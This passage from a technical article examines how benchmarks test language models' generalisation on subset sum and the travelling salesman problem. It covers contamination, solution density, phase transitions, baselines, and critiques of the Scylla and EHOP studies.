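A program then checks the model's answer. It should test the answer against the list and the target rather than compare it with the planted subset, because 24 + 38 + 56 + 90 is also 208. For the TSP, Yang and colleagues' checker distinguishes between tours that have the wrong number of cities, include a city that does not exist, repeat a city or exceed the length limit.

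Finally, the program removes duplicates. Two lists with the same numbers in a different order are the same instance, and so are two distance grids that differ only in how they number the cities. Comparing the raw text misses both kinds of duplicate. Duplicates are most likely when instances are small. Ignoring order, there are only 15,504 lists of five different numbers up to 20, so a large training set could contain most of them. With ten different numbers up to 9,999, there are about 10³³ lists, so an accidental repeat is practically impossible.

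### When nobody knows the training data

Researchers need to know what the training data contained before they can call a test out of distribution. For most large language models, only the developer knows this, and even the developer cannot easily search all the data. If the training data included the test itself, a problem known as contamination, a high score may reflect memorised answers.

Public training data can be searched for copies of a test set. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) searched a collection of training tables for a test set about women's employment and found all 753 rows, including the answers the model was supposed to predict. Some column names differed slightly between the two copies, so a search that required identical names could have missed the match.

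Researchers without access to a model's training data can look for leaked test questions in its output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base a few multiple-choice questions as examples, and the model's output contained other questions from the same test set. The paper, published in November 2026, reports that contamination worsened sharply in the preceding month and now reaches base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training.

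Researchers usually generate fresh instances for every test to avoid contamination. Li and colleagues call their benchmark free of contamination for this reason, and for maps of about fifty cities the claim is sound if it means only that models have not memorised the answers. But fresh instances can still be in-distribution, as they are when a developer has trained the model on output from the same public generator. Yang and colleagues warn that developers could optimise models for the benchmark they built without improving reasoning elsewhere.

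TSPLIB's maps are realistic, but they have been public for decades, so a model may have seen them in training. *The TSP phase transition* (Gent and Walsh, 1996), a study of search programs, used a method that avoids this problem. It drew random sets of 24 cities from the capitals of the 48 contiguous US states. There are about 3 × 10¹³ such sets, all with a realistic layout and nearly all certain to be new.

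Another substitute is to ask the model to write typical inputs for a task. Qi and colleagues did this with each model and treated numbers outside those inputs as unfamiliar. This works with any chatbot, but the inputs it writes are only indirect evidence of what its training data contained.

The most reliable way to build an out-of-distribution test set is to control the training set. Researchers who train a small model from scratch know every instance it was trained on, though their results may not carry over to large models. Those who fine-tune an existing model know which instances they added, but not what the model had already learned about the problem.

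The shift between training and test data can be modest. Li and colleagues trained on maps of 10 to 45 cities and tested on maps of 45 to 55, at most 22% beyond the largest training size. Zhu and colleagues set aside 22 of their 70 TSPLIB maps as unseen and used the other 48 to select generators and for the final stage of training. Their best overall result, an average gap of 1.05%, covers all 70 maps, so the network had already seen more than two thirds of them.

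### Why a new number range changes the difficulty

Ten numbers have 1,023 non-empty subsets. If the numbers go up to 100, their total averages about 500, so there are only about 500 possible subset sums and many targets have several solutions. If the numbers go up to 9,999, there are about 50,000 possible sums, and a planted solution is usually the only one.

The number of accidental solutions is easy to estimate. For *n* random numbers up to *L*, the subset sums form a bell-shaped curve around half the list's total, with a standard deviation of about $L\sqrt{n/12}$. If the planted subset is random too, the expected number of other subsets with the same sum is roughly

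$$\frac{2^n}{L\sqrt{\pi n/3}}.$$

For ten numbers this gives about 3 when *L* is 100 and about 0.03 when *L* is 9,999. A model that tries subsets in random order and stops at the first success needs about 205 attempts on average when there are four solutions, and about 512 when there is one. Its accuracy could fall on the larger numbers because it stops before finding a solution, even though its method is the same and it has memorised nothing.

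Researchers often summarise the balance between the length of the list and the size of its numbers by the density,

$$d = \frac{n}{\log_2(\text{largest number})}.$$

*On the Hardness of Almost All Subset Sum Problems by Ordinary Branch-and-Bound* (2020) credits this definition to Lagarias and Odlyzko in 1985. The logarithm is roughly the number of binary digits in the largest number, so a density above 1 means the list has more numbers than its largest number has binary digits. The table below applies both formulas to the two lists above and to three levels of Yang and colleagues' benchmark, assuming random numbers and a random planted subset.

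| Instance | Density | Expected further solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 numbers up to 100 | 1.5 | about 3 |
| 10 numbers up to 9,999 | 0.75 | about 0.03 |
| Yang and colleagues, level 1: 5 numbers up to 100 | 0.75 | about 0.1 |
| Yang and colleagues, level 10: 200 numbers up to 2,000 | 18 | about 10⁵⁶ |
| Yang and colleagues, level 13: 600 numbers up to 2,000 | 55 | about 10¹⁷⁶ |

Higher levels of the benchmark have longer lists, which make the problem harder, but also far more solutions, which make it easier. If a model fails at level 13, where solutions are plentiful, the likely causes are the length of the text and errors in long additions.

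### Phase transitions

As density falls through a narrow range, random instances go from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. Researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with the freezing of water.

The clearest case is number partitioning, a special case of subset sum in which the target is half the total, so that the list splits into two parts with equal sums. Mertens (2003), in *The Easiest Hard Problem*, gives a simple derivation. A list of *N* numbers with *B* binary digits has 2ᴺ ways of assigning the numbers to two sides. The expected number of assignments that balance exactly is about

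$$\sqrt{\frac{6}{\pi N}}\;2^{N-B}.$$

Each additional number nearly doubles this count. For 20-digit binary numbers, which go up to about a million, the count is about 0.01 for a list of 15 numbers and about 260 for a list of 30. It passes 1 at a list length of *N* = 21.8.

The amount of searching needed changes at the same point. Mertens reports how many steps two exact search programs needed on random lists of such numbers. The number of steps grew exponentially up to about 23 numbers and then began to fall, because perfect splits became common and the programs could stop as soon as they found one. With more than 80 numbers, the better program found a perfect split on its first attempt. That attempt uses only a heuristic called differencing, which repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference.

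This complicates tests of size generalisation. A model that had learned only differencing would fail on most lists of 20 such numbers and succeed on nearly all lists of 100. This would look like excellent generalisation, but the longer lists are easy enough to solve with a simple rule.

*Statistical Mechanics of an NP-complete Problem* (Sasamoto, Toyoizumi and Nishimori) extended the analysis to subset sum with any target. The transition occurs at a density of about 1 when the target is half the list's total. When the target is nearer to zero or to the whole total, fewer subsets have sums close to it, so the transition occurs at a higher density. A generator that plants subsets of three numbers therefore produces instances with fewer accidental solutions than one that plants half the list, even if both draw the same numbers.

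Below the transition density, a random target usually has no solution, but a planted instance always has one. How hard it is to find depends on the method. According to *Fine-grained deterministic hardness of the shortest vector problem* (2025), a program that could find the shortest vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, would solve almost all instances with density below 0.9408. In practice, researchers use approximate methods to find this vector. *On the Hardness of Almost All Subset Sum Problems by Ordinary Branch-and-Bound* proves that almost all low-density instances are still hard for a standard search that decides whether to include each number in turn. A language model that works through the problem in its own text is more likely to search this way than to do lattice calculations.

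*Fractal and Multi-Fractal Analysis for A Family of Subset Sum Functions* (2018) states the common view that instances with density close to 1 are very hard. That view concerns typical instances. *Dense Subset Sum may be the hardest* (2015) proves that a sufficiently fast method for every instance with density above 1.003 could be used to solve all instances slightly faster than by splitting the list in half. Specially constructed dense instances can therefore be hard, although random ones are easy.

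Gent and Walsh found a similar transition in the TSP. They asked whether a map has a tour of length at most *l*. For *n* cities placed at random on an area *A*, the answer depends mainly on the ratio

$$\frac{l}{\sqrt{nA}}.$$

With 24 cities on a square of side 1,000, the shortest tour averaged 4,158, a ratio of about 0.85. A search program finishes quickly if the limit on tour length is far above that length, because many tours satisfy it, or far below, because the program soon rules out every partial tour. The median search was longest where half of the maps had a tour within the limit. This peak was clear for 18 or more cities, but with six or twelve cities the search was never long. Tests of language models on fewer than ten cities are therefore too small for this effect to matter much.

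On the sets of 24 US capitals, the transition came at a smaller ratio, and the search usually took longer than on random maps. A model could do worse on real maps for the same reason. The range of distances also affects difficulty. In *Phase Transitions and Backbones of the Asymmetric Traveling Salesman Problem*, Zhang (2004) studied maps on which the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. Instances went from easy to difficult for an exact search program as the distances became more precise.

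Researchers disagree about how to choose test instances. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) recommends drawing them from the transition region, because most instances sampled evenly across the whole range are easy to decide from simple counts. Yang and colleagues prefer a series of levels from easy to hard, and argue that instances which are hard for a solver program need not be hard for a language model. Their 3-SAT levels go from 5 to 80 variables, all with one condition per variable. This is far below the transition at 4.27, so the transition cannot explain a fall in accuracy across the levels. Yang and colleagues also used model scores to order similar settings and to check that the levels run from above 90% success to below 10%. That accuracy falls at all is therefore partly a result of how the levels were chosen, though comparing models at each level is still informative.

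### Baselines and matched instances

A travelling salesman problem with five cities has 4!/2 = 12 distinct tours, so a random tour is the shortest about 8% of the time. With ten cities, the chance falls to one in 181,440. Any fall in accuracy between the two sizes should be judged against this change. In subset sum, a random non-empty subset of ten numbers is right about 0.1% of the time if there is one solution and 0.4% if there are four. On a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, random guessing is right 50% of the time.

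Chance is easy to beat, so a test also needs the scores of simple heuristics on the same instances. An instance with only one solution can still be easy for a heuristic. Qi and colleagues' sample list with target 240 has a single solution, yet taking the largest number that fits finds it. Mertens gives a list on which two heuristics fail: 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, which splits evenly into 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4. Placing each number, from the largest down, on the side with the smaller total leaves a difference of 4, and differencing leaves a difference of 2. Lists like this can distinguish a model that searches from one that follows either heuristic.

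The cleanest comparison uses matched instances, which are pairs that differ in only one respect. Multiplying the list 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and its target 26 by 97 gives 291, 485, 776, 1261, 2037 with target 2522. The same two subsets solve both versions, and the rule of taking the largest number that fits makes the same choices. Only the written numbers and the arithmetic on them change. A drop in accuracy between the two versions therefore cannot be due to scarcer solutions, whereas a drop can be when the generator draws larger numbers. The density calculated by the formula falls from 1.1 to 0.45 although the number of solutions is unchanged, because the formula describes random lists and not multiples of a smaller one.

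For the TSP, multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves the best tour unchanged, and renumbering the cities changes only the city labels in it. A model that does well only when the best tour visits the cities roughly in numerical order will do worse on the renumbered versions.

Instances of different sizes are harder to match. When a random list grows from ten numbers to twenty, the largest number has to rise from 100 to about 72,000 to keep the expected number of further solutions at about three. Keeping the range fixed increases the number of solutions, while widening it gives the numbers more digits. A single comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of list length, and a careful study needs at least one series with a fixed range and one with a widening range.

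### A checklist for judging a test

- Does the author know what the model trained on, or only assume it? Could the model have trained on output from the same generator?
- In which respect do the test instances differ from the training data, and does anything else change with it, such as the number of solutions or the length of the reply?
- Can the model finish the required steps within its token limit? Does the study count unfinished replies separately?
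- Does the checker accept every correct answer, including those that the generator did not plant?
- Is the reference tour the shortest one, or only the best that a heuristic found?
- What do random guessing and the simple heuristics score on the same instances?
- Do matched pairs show the same fall as the overall averages?
- Are there enough instances? At an accuracy near 50%, the 90 instances per level in Yang and colleagues' benchmark leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and the 256 in each of Qi and colleagues' test sets leave about 6.

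## Tests that change the numbers

In October 2024, Qi and colleagues published the main study that changes the numbers in both subset sum and the TSP while keeping instances about the same size. They ran their test, Scylla, on 28 models to find out how models' reliance on memorised patterns changes as tasks get harder. They presented the study in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### Two test sets for each model

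Earlier benchmarks made tasks harder mainly by lengthening the input. Qi and colleagues objected that models often do worse on long inputs whatever the task, so a fall in accuracy might come from the length alone. They kept input lengths in a narrow range and varied the difficulty by changing the task. They also wanted tasks that require no knowledge beyond adding and comparing whole numbers, and generated new instances for every evaluation.

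Qi and colleagues sorted 17 of Scylla's 20 tasks into five levels by how the running time of the usual algorithms grows with the length of the list, *N*.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| *N* | find the smallest, largest or most frequent number |
| *N* to *N*² | find the *k*-th largest number, find two numbers with a given sum, sort a list, remove duplicates |
| *N*² to *N*³ | find three numbers with a given sum, with a sum in a given range, or with a sum divisible by ten |
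| *N*³ to *N*⁴ | the same three tasks with four numbers |
| 2ᴺ | the same three tasks with a subset of any size, and the TSP |

Qi and colleagues built the in-distribution set from familiar inputs, which they got by asking each model for random inputs to test a program that solves the task. The models produced lists of non-negative whole numbers or, for the TSP, distance grids. The researchers typically collected at least 10,000 inputs per task, containing about 100,000 numbers in total. Most of the numbers were below 100, and most lists had between 4 and 16 entries.

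For the out-of-distribution set, a program made lists of the same lengths as the model's own but filled them with numbers from 0 to 9,999 that the model had not produced. About 90% of the numbers in that range have four digits. Qi and colleagues removed invalid and duplicate instances and kept 256 in each set. The models then solved these instances with a chain of thought.

### The generalisation score

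Qi and colleagues combined the two accuracies into one score,

$$S = A_{\text{OOD}} - \max(0,\; A_{\text{ID}} - A_{\text{OOD}}),$$

where $A_{\text{ID}}$ is the accuracy on familiar numbers and $A_{\text{OOD}}$ the accuracy on unfamiliar ones. A model that solves 80% of the familiar instances and 60% of the unfamiliar ones has a gap of 0.2 and a score of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The score is 1 for a model that is always right, and negative for one that is less than half as accurate on unfamiliar numbers as on familiar ones.

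| Model | *N* | *N* to *N*² | *N*² to *N*³ | *N*³ to *N*⁴ | 2ᴺ | Level with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.949 | 0.680 | 2ᴺ |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.847 | 0.516 | 0.262 | *N*³ to *N*⁴ |
| GPT-4o | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.787 | 0.457 | 0.238 | *N*³ to *N*⁴ |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.768 | 0.517 | −0.008 | 2ᴺ |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.982 | 0.890 | −0.087 | −0.233 | −0.015 | *N*² to *N*³ |
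| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.667 | 0.603 | 0.047 | 0.025 | −0.003 | *N* to *N*² |

At the hardest level, which contains subset sum and the TSP, only o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, did well. Qwen2.5-7B came fourth with 0.136, and the 24 models below it scored between −0.065 and 0.079. Differences among those 24 mean little because, at accuracies near 10%, sampling error alone gives the score a margin of about ±0.04, even averaged over four tasks.

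Different accuracies can also produce the same score. A model with 90% accuracy on familiar numbers and 50% on unfamiliar ones scores 0.1, and so does a model with 10% on both. GPT-4o's score of 0.238 is consistent with any accuracy on unfamiliar numbers from 24% to 62%. The range for o1-mini is narrower, from 68% to 84%, because a model can only score high if its accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar numbers are close.

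All 28 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are not a guide to current models. Reasoning models also had an advantage in a later, separate test on the TSP. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports an accuracy of 56.4% for o3-mini and 45.8% for o1, compared with 13.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without reasoning training.

### The generalisation valley

For most models, the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar numbers was small on the easiest tasks, grew with difficulty, and shrank again on the hardest. Qi and colleagues call this pattern the generalisation valley and the difficulty level with the largest gap the critical complexity. They interpret the critical complexity as the point where the model relies most on memorisation, and as an upper limit on its ability to generalise. In the Llama-3.1 family, the critical complexity rose one level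 with each increase in model size, from 8 billion to 70 billion to 405 billion parameters.

The same pattern can appear without any memorisation. The gap cannot be larger than the accuracy on familiar numbers, so it has to shrink as that accuracy approaches zero. On very easy tasks, both accuracies are close to 100% and the gap is small for that reason. Suppose that unfamiliar numbers simply make every task as hard as the next level up:

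| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar numbers | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy on unfamiliar numbers | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Gap | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

This invented model has a valley with a critical complexity at level 3, where the gap is largest, although the change in difficulty is always one level. The peak disappears if we measure the change in the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds fall by a factor of about 8 at levels 2 and 4 but only 5 at level 3.

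The critical complexity may therefore mark little more than the level at which a model's accuracy passes through the middle of its range. Larger models reach higher levels before that happens, which would explain why the critical complexity shifts with model size. A high critical complexity does not guarantee good generalisation. GPT-4o-mini has a higher critical complexity than GPT-4o, which Qi and colleagues tentatively attribute to better training, but it scores −0.008 at the hardest level, compared with 0.238 for GPT-4o.

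### o1-mini's short answers

Qi and colleagues looked at how o1-mini solved the unfamiliar instances. One subset sum input was the list 4331, 7679, 6499, 6300, 1993, 4301, 7760 with target 18304. The model replied with only the subset 7679, 4331, 4301, 1993, which is correct. About 35 of its 256 subset-sum answers gave only a subset. In about 15 others, it said it had evaluated different combinations and then showed the addition for the subset it had chosen. About 25 TSP answers gave only the tour, and about 50 more described a search but left out most of it. In one of these, with five cities, o1-mini said it had compared all possible routes and found two tied for the shortest, with length 2515.

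Qi and colleagues call this implicit reasoning, but the model may have done more work than its short reply shows. OpenAI concealed o1-mini's chain of thought, so the visible text was only what the model wrote afterwards. The hidden chain could have listed all 127 non-empty subsets, or just a few lucky guesses followed by corrections.

The printed instances rule out one simple explanation, which is repeatedly taking the largest number that still fits. On the list above, this method picks 7760, 7679 and 1993 and stops 872 short of the target. It also fails on the study's other subset-sum example, the list 3516, 9902, 8014, 3841, 3917, 5729 with target 21,100. But neither instance needs much searching. The second list adds up to 34,919, so one only needs to find numbers totalling 13,819 to leave out. The pair 9902 and 3917 has that total, and there are only 15 pairs to try.

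In a third example, the task was to find the longest increasing subsequence, the longest rising sequence that remains after deleting numbers from a list. Llama-3.1-405B wrote out a dynamic-programming table. o1-mini built a candidate by inspection, then corrected it where it did not rise. Both answers were correct. Qi and colleagues took o1-mini's shorter solution as a sign of stronger generalisation. Llama's answer is better evidence that a model has learned a procedure, because its steps work on any list, while o1-mini's repair might fail on a longer one.

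o1-mini's high accuracy is still the most informative result in the study. At least two thirds of its answers on unfamiliar instances at the hardest level were correct. Stored answers cannot explain this, since the lists were new and consisted mostly of four-digit numbers. The result shows that the model had some method that worked on small instances with new numbers. It gives no information about larger ones.

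### Why a gap is weak evidence of memorisation

A low score on unfamiliar numbers is harder to interpret, because the two test sets differ in more than familiarity.

Four-digit sums are harder to calculate than two-digit sums, and even a small error rate matters over many steps. Suppose a procedure needs 60 additions, all of them correct. A model that gets 99.9% of two-digit additions and 99% of four-digit additions right will solve 94% of the familiar instances and 55% of the unfamiliar ones. Its score would be 0.15, although it followed the same procedure on both sets and memorised nothing.

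Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, measured this kind of error in newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 100 pairs of equally long numbers to add at every length from 1 to 100 digits, and asked it to write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models made a noticeable share of errors by 20 digits. In most mistakes, the model either shifted one number against the other or carried wrongly where a column added up to 9 or 10. These two errors explained 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes. The carrying errors were largely independent of one another, so the chance of a correct sum shrank with each additional column that added up to 9 or 10, as in the calculation above.

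Part of the difficulty comes from how a model reads numbers. GPT-5 splits digits into groups of three from the left, so 99 is a single token, while 7679 becomes 767 and 9. Bie and colleagues found it more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. To add 4301 to a running total of 12010, the model reads the total as 120 and 10, and the new number as 430 and 1. The first token counts hundreds in the total but tens in the new number. Checking a subset also means adding several numbers, which can produce larger carries than adding two. Bie and colleagues cite *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), which studied smaller models adding several three-digit numbers and attributed their errors to carries that the models failed to anticipate.

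Scylla's numbers have only four digits, and its prompt lets the model work in steps, so strong models probably made few slips of this kind. Nobody has measured how much of the gap such slips account for in the weaker models of 2024. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that every model tested did worse on school mathematics problems in Bangla as the numbers grew longer, with GPT-4 scoring 58% on problems with five-digit numbers. Problems with longer numbers may also be harder in other ways, so this comparison has the same weakness as Scylla's.

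The closest parallel in which researchers tried to separate the two effects is a dispute about GSM-Symbolic, a test built from 100 school word problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote 50 variants of each problem with different names and numbers. They found that models did worse on the variants and attributed this to a lack of genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. It also showed that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had stated that the range did not increase significantly.

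When Długosz and colleagues then estimated the effect of number size separately, the remaining difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for four of the eight models. When the models wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, number size had no significant effect on any of them. A non-significant result does not prove that there is no effect, particularly with only 100 original problems. For two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data. All the models were small, with fewer than 30 billion parameters. But the numbers changed much less in size than in Scylla, where most go from two digits to four.

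Subset sum instances with larger numbers also have fewer accidental solutions, as the density calculation shows. The TSP largely avoids this problem, because every map has a shortest tour whatever the distances, and larger distances only make exact ties for shortest rarer. Separate TSP scores would therefore be easier to interpret than the combined score for the hardest level.

The lists may also differ in structure. The example inputs that Qi and colleagues print are very regular. For the task of finding a subset with a sum between 52 and 56, the list runs from 3 to 51 in steps of four. Six pairs of these numbers, such as 3 and 51, add up to 54, and each pair solves the instance. If the models' own test inputs were often like this, the in-distribution set was easier than a set of random lists of small numbers would have been. The out-of-distribution lists were random draws, so they lacked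 these regularities.

"Unfamiliar" may also be the wrong word for the new numbers. The list that o1-mini solved contains 1993, which appears often as a year in the internet text used to train models, even if the model did not write it as a test input. Each model wrote its own inputs, so the models were also tested on different lists. A model that wrote very easy lists would have a higher accuracy on familiar numbers, and therefore a larger gap and a lower score.

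### Are the hardest tasks hard?

Qi and colleagues sort Scylla's tasks into levels by the running time of algorithms. They describe this as treating language models as executors of algorithms, and argue that their results confirm time complexity as a meaningful way to classify tasks. At least one task was placed at the hardest level by mistake.

Finding a subset whose sum is divisible by ten takes about 10 × *N* steps. Only the last digit of a sum matters, so a dynamic-programming table needs just ten columns, one for each possible last digit. The task therefore belongs at the easiest level, but Qi and colleagues assign it exponential time on the grounds that a program has to go through all the subsets.

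For lists of ten or more numbers, running totals from the left are enough to find a solution without a table. If a total ends in 0, the numbers up to that point are a solution. If none does, the first ten totals share only nine possible last digits, so two of them must end in the same digit, and the numbers added between those two totals sum to a multiple of ten. For example, the list 6, 7, 14, 9 has running totals of 6, 13, 27 and 36. The first and last both end in 6, so 7 + 14 + 9 = 30 is a solution. A guess also has a fair chance of being right, since about one random subset in ten is a solution.

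The other multiple-of-ten tasks, which ask for three or four numbers, also take only linear time, because the table just has to record how many numbers have been used. Finding four numbers with a given sum is also easier than its level suggests, because a program can store the sums of all pairs and look for two that add up to the target, which takes on the order of *N*² steps. For the TSP, Qi and colleagues describe generating every route and give the running time as 2ᴺ, but the number of routes grows much faster than that. A bound close to 2ᴺ requires the Held–Karp table.

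Growth rates matter little for such short lists. A list of seven numbers contains 35 triples, 35 groups of four and 127 non-empty subsets, so three of the five levels involve searches of similar size. Keeping lengths fixed prevents length from distorting the comparison, but it also removes most of the difference between an exponential algorithm and a fast one.

*LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning models write more tokens on tasks with a higher time complexity. It gave five open models 12 tasks on inputs of 10 to 100 items. The ranking of tasks by token count was almost unrelated to the ranking by worst-case running time, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.21. Subset sum took about 3,500 tokens on average, while sorting took about 5,500. Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting takes more tokens because the answer itself is long and one mistake can make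 the rest of it wrong, whereas a model can often find a subset by trying a few plausible candidates.

Two of their tasks show how much a model's token use depends on the number of solutions. In one, the model looks for four numbers that add up exactly to the target. In the other, no exact solution exists, and the model has to find the four numbers whose sum is closest to the target. Both tasks have the same worst-case running time, but the exact version took about 2,000 tokens on average and the closest version about 10,900. Long lists contain many exact matches, and the model can stop as soon as it finds one, but it cannot be sure that a sum is the closest without ruling out the others.

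These results also undermine another way Qi and colleagues used the levels. Both fast and slow algorithms can solve the three tasks outside the five levels, and they tried to work out which kind a model used. For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, they compared the model's accuracy on such a task with its accuracy at each level, and inferred that it used an algorithm with the running time of the level that matched. This only works if accuracy depends on little besides running time. The comparison would not distinguish a model that made many errors with a fast algorithm from one that made few errors with a slow algorithm.

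### Changing the numbers and nothing else

No published study seems to have repeated Scylla on newer models or answered these objections. Later benchmarks vary the size of the numbers in subset sum along with other features. *NP-Engine* (2025) sets its difficulty levels by the length of the list, the usual size of the solution and the range of the numbers together, and Li and colleagues use the same scheme. Both also ask for the solution that uses the most numbers. For the list 2, 3, 7, 8, 5 with target 10, the pairs 3 + 7 and 2 + 8 reach the target, but only 2 + 3 + 5 is correct. A model can no longer stop at the first subset it finds, so a low score at the upper levels could have any of several causes.

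*Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?* (2024) tested language models on graph problems after training them on a known set of such problems. The models did reasonably well when the numbers followed a different pattern from those in training, but much worse when the problem required a different kind of reasoning. This suggests that new numbers alone are one of the milder changes, at least for models recently trained on the same task.

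Specialised route-finding networks can be more sensitive. *Diversity Optimization for Travelling Salesman Problem via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested networks trained on maps of 50 cities by multiplying every distance in the test maps by 100, which leaves the best tour unchanged. The tours of one network, POMO, became up to 30% longer than the best, and those of another, Sym-NCO, up to 83% longer. An added component made POMO completely insensitive to the change. These networks take coordinates as input, not text, so the figures do not apply to language models. But the main doubts about Scylla do not apply to this test, because the enlarged maps are no harder than the originals.

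The same design would be easy to apply to language models. The test's code is public as *SCYLLA* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024), and most of the numbers the models wrote were no larger than 100. Multiplying such a list and its target by 97, as in the earlier example of a matched pair, gives numbers up to 9,700, which is within Scylla's range for unfamiliar numbers. The solutions stay the same even for sums divisible by ten, because 97 shares no factor with 10. A model that did much worse on the multiplied lists would be struggling with the size or the unfamiliarity of the numbers, and letting it use a calculator for the additions would help to show which.

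## Tests that change the wording or the rules

Rewording a problem avoids the main doubts about Scylla because the numbers stay the same. But when accuracy differs, it is hard to tell which feature of the presentation caused the difference.

### Counterfactual tasks

The method goes back to *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which changed one of the usual conditions in each of 11 tasks that language models did well. It called the changed versions counterfactual tasks. One was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8, so 15 + 24 makes 40 instead of 39. The column-by-column procedure is the same as in base 10. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of the additions right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. In another task, GPT-4 judged whether a chess opening was legal after the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. Its accuracy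 fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

A model might fail such a task because it overlooked the new condition. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question that depends on the same condition. For base 9, they asked for the number that follows a given one. GPT-4 was right 90% of the time, so it usually understood the rule but could not add with it reliably. Sixteen worked examples raised its base-9 accuracy to 88.4%, so it already had much of the ability but needed prompting to use it. GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in the rarer bases 9 and 11.

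Wu and colleagues point out that a changed task can take more steps than the original. A musician asked for a note of a melody in an unusual key may recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it. A model that works this way has more chances to make a mistake, although needing the extra step may suggest that it depends on the familiar version.

### The same instance in eight versions

Duchnowski and colleagues applied the idea to NP-hard problems in February 2025 with a test set called EHOP (Everyday Hard Optimization Problems). It covers the TSP, knapsack and graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two connected points match. Each instance appears in textbook wording and as three everyday stories. The TSP stories are the seating plan for hostile delegates, a daily order of tasks that minimises time spent rearranging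 a workspace, and an exercise plan that keeps similar activities apart.

All four versions also exist with an inverted rule. For the TSP, the goal becomes the longest round trip. To keep the answer the same, Duchnowski and colleagues replace each distance *d* with

$$d' = m + s - d,$$

where *m* is the largest distance on the map and *s* is a random whole number between 1 and the number of cities. Every tour of *n* cities uses *n* distances, so a tour of length *L* gets the new length *n*(*m* + *s*) − *L*, and the shortest tour becomes the longest. In one of their examples with four cities, *m* + *s* is 19:

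| Tour | Original length | New length |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2–3–4–1 | 30 | 46 |
| 1–2–4–3–1 | 40 | 36 |
| 1–3–2–4–1 | 48 | 28 |

Nearest neighbour can also be adapted to the new map. Always going to the farthest unvisited city there produces the same tour that nearest neighbour produces on the old map, so a model that relied on this heuristic would do just as well if it switched to choosing the farthest city.

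In inverted knapsack, the task is to find the least valuable items that reach a minimum weight, which are the items left out of the original knapsack. In inverted graph colouring, points that are not connected must have different colours, and the network is redrawn so that the same colouring is correct. EHOP does not include subset sum, but it could be inverted in a similar way to knapsack, by asking which of 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21 to remove so that the rest add up to 26, instead of which add up to 26.

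### How GPT-4o did on the TSP

The table gives the share of the 150 random maps on which GPT-4o found the best tour. The story columns are averages over the three stories.

| How GPT-4o answered | Textbook | Textbook, inverted | Stories | Stories, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solved example, no working | 34.7% | 14.0% | 26.4% | 24.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 31.3% | 17.3% | 29.6% | 28.7% |
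| One example with its working | 37.3% | 28.0% | 28.2% | 24.9% |
| Program for the Gurobi solver | 86.0% | 75.3% | 48.9% | 37.8% |

With one solved example and no working, GPT-4o scored 20.7 percentage points lower when the rule was inverted and 8.3 points lower when the problem was written as a story. Its score on the textbook version was close to that of the nearest-neighbour method, which scores 30.7% on the same maps. A random tour is best on about 7% of them. If the versions are treated as independent samples, each loss has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the loss from inversion is clearly real and the loss from the stories is borderline. Comparing the results map by map would be more precise.

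When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, the stories lowered its accuracy by only 1.7 points, so it could evidently interpret them. Inversion still lowered accuracy by 14 points in textbook wording, partly because more replies contained no readable tour (12.7%, compared with 0.7% in the original version). Among readable replies, accuracy fell from about 32% to 20%.

The inverted stories, which Duchnowski and colleagues report only in an appendix, are the most informative part of the table. Asking for a maximum instead of a minimum lowered GPT-4o's score by 20.7 points in textbook wording but by only 2.4 in the stories. The open model Llama-3.1-70B shows the same pattern, falling from 28.7% to 4.7% in textbook wording and from 14.7% to 12.0% in the stories. The inverted goal therefore causes trouble mainly when the text otherwise reads like the famous problem.

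Duchnowski and colleagues also tested GPT-4o only on maps where nearest neighbour fails. With one solved example and no working, it found the best tour on 15.3% of them in textbook wording and 10.7% when inverted, a difference of 4.6 points, compared with 20.7 on the random maps. Most of its textbook advantage on the random maps therefore came from maps that nearest neighbour solves. This would make sense if GPT-4o went to nearby cities when asked the familiar question and often failed to apply the mirror-image rule to the inverted one. The third row of the table fits this explanation, because the loss from inversion shrank to 9.3 points when the worked example demonstrated the greedy method in the matching wording. The comparison between the two sets of maps is not conclusive, though, because low scores leave less room to fall.

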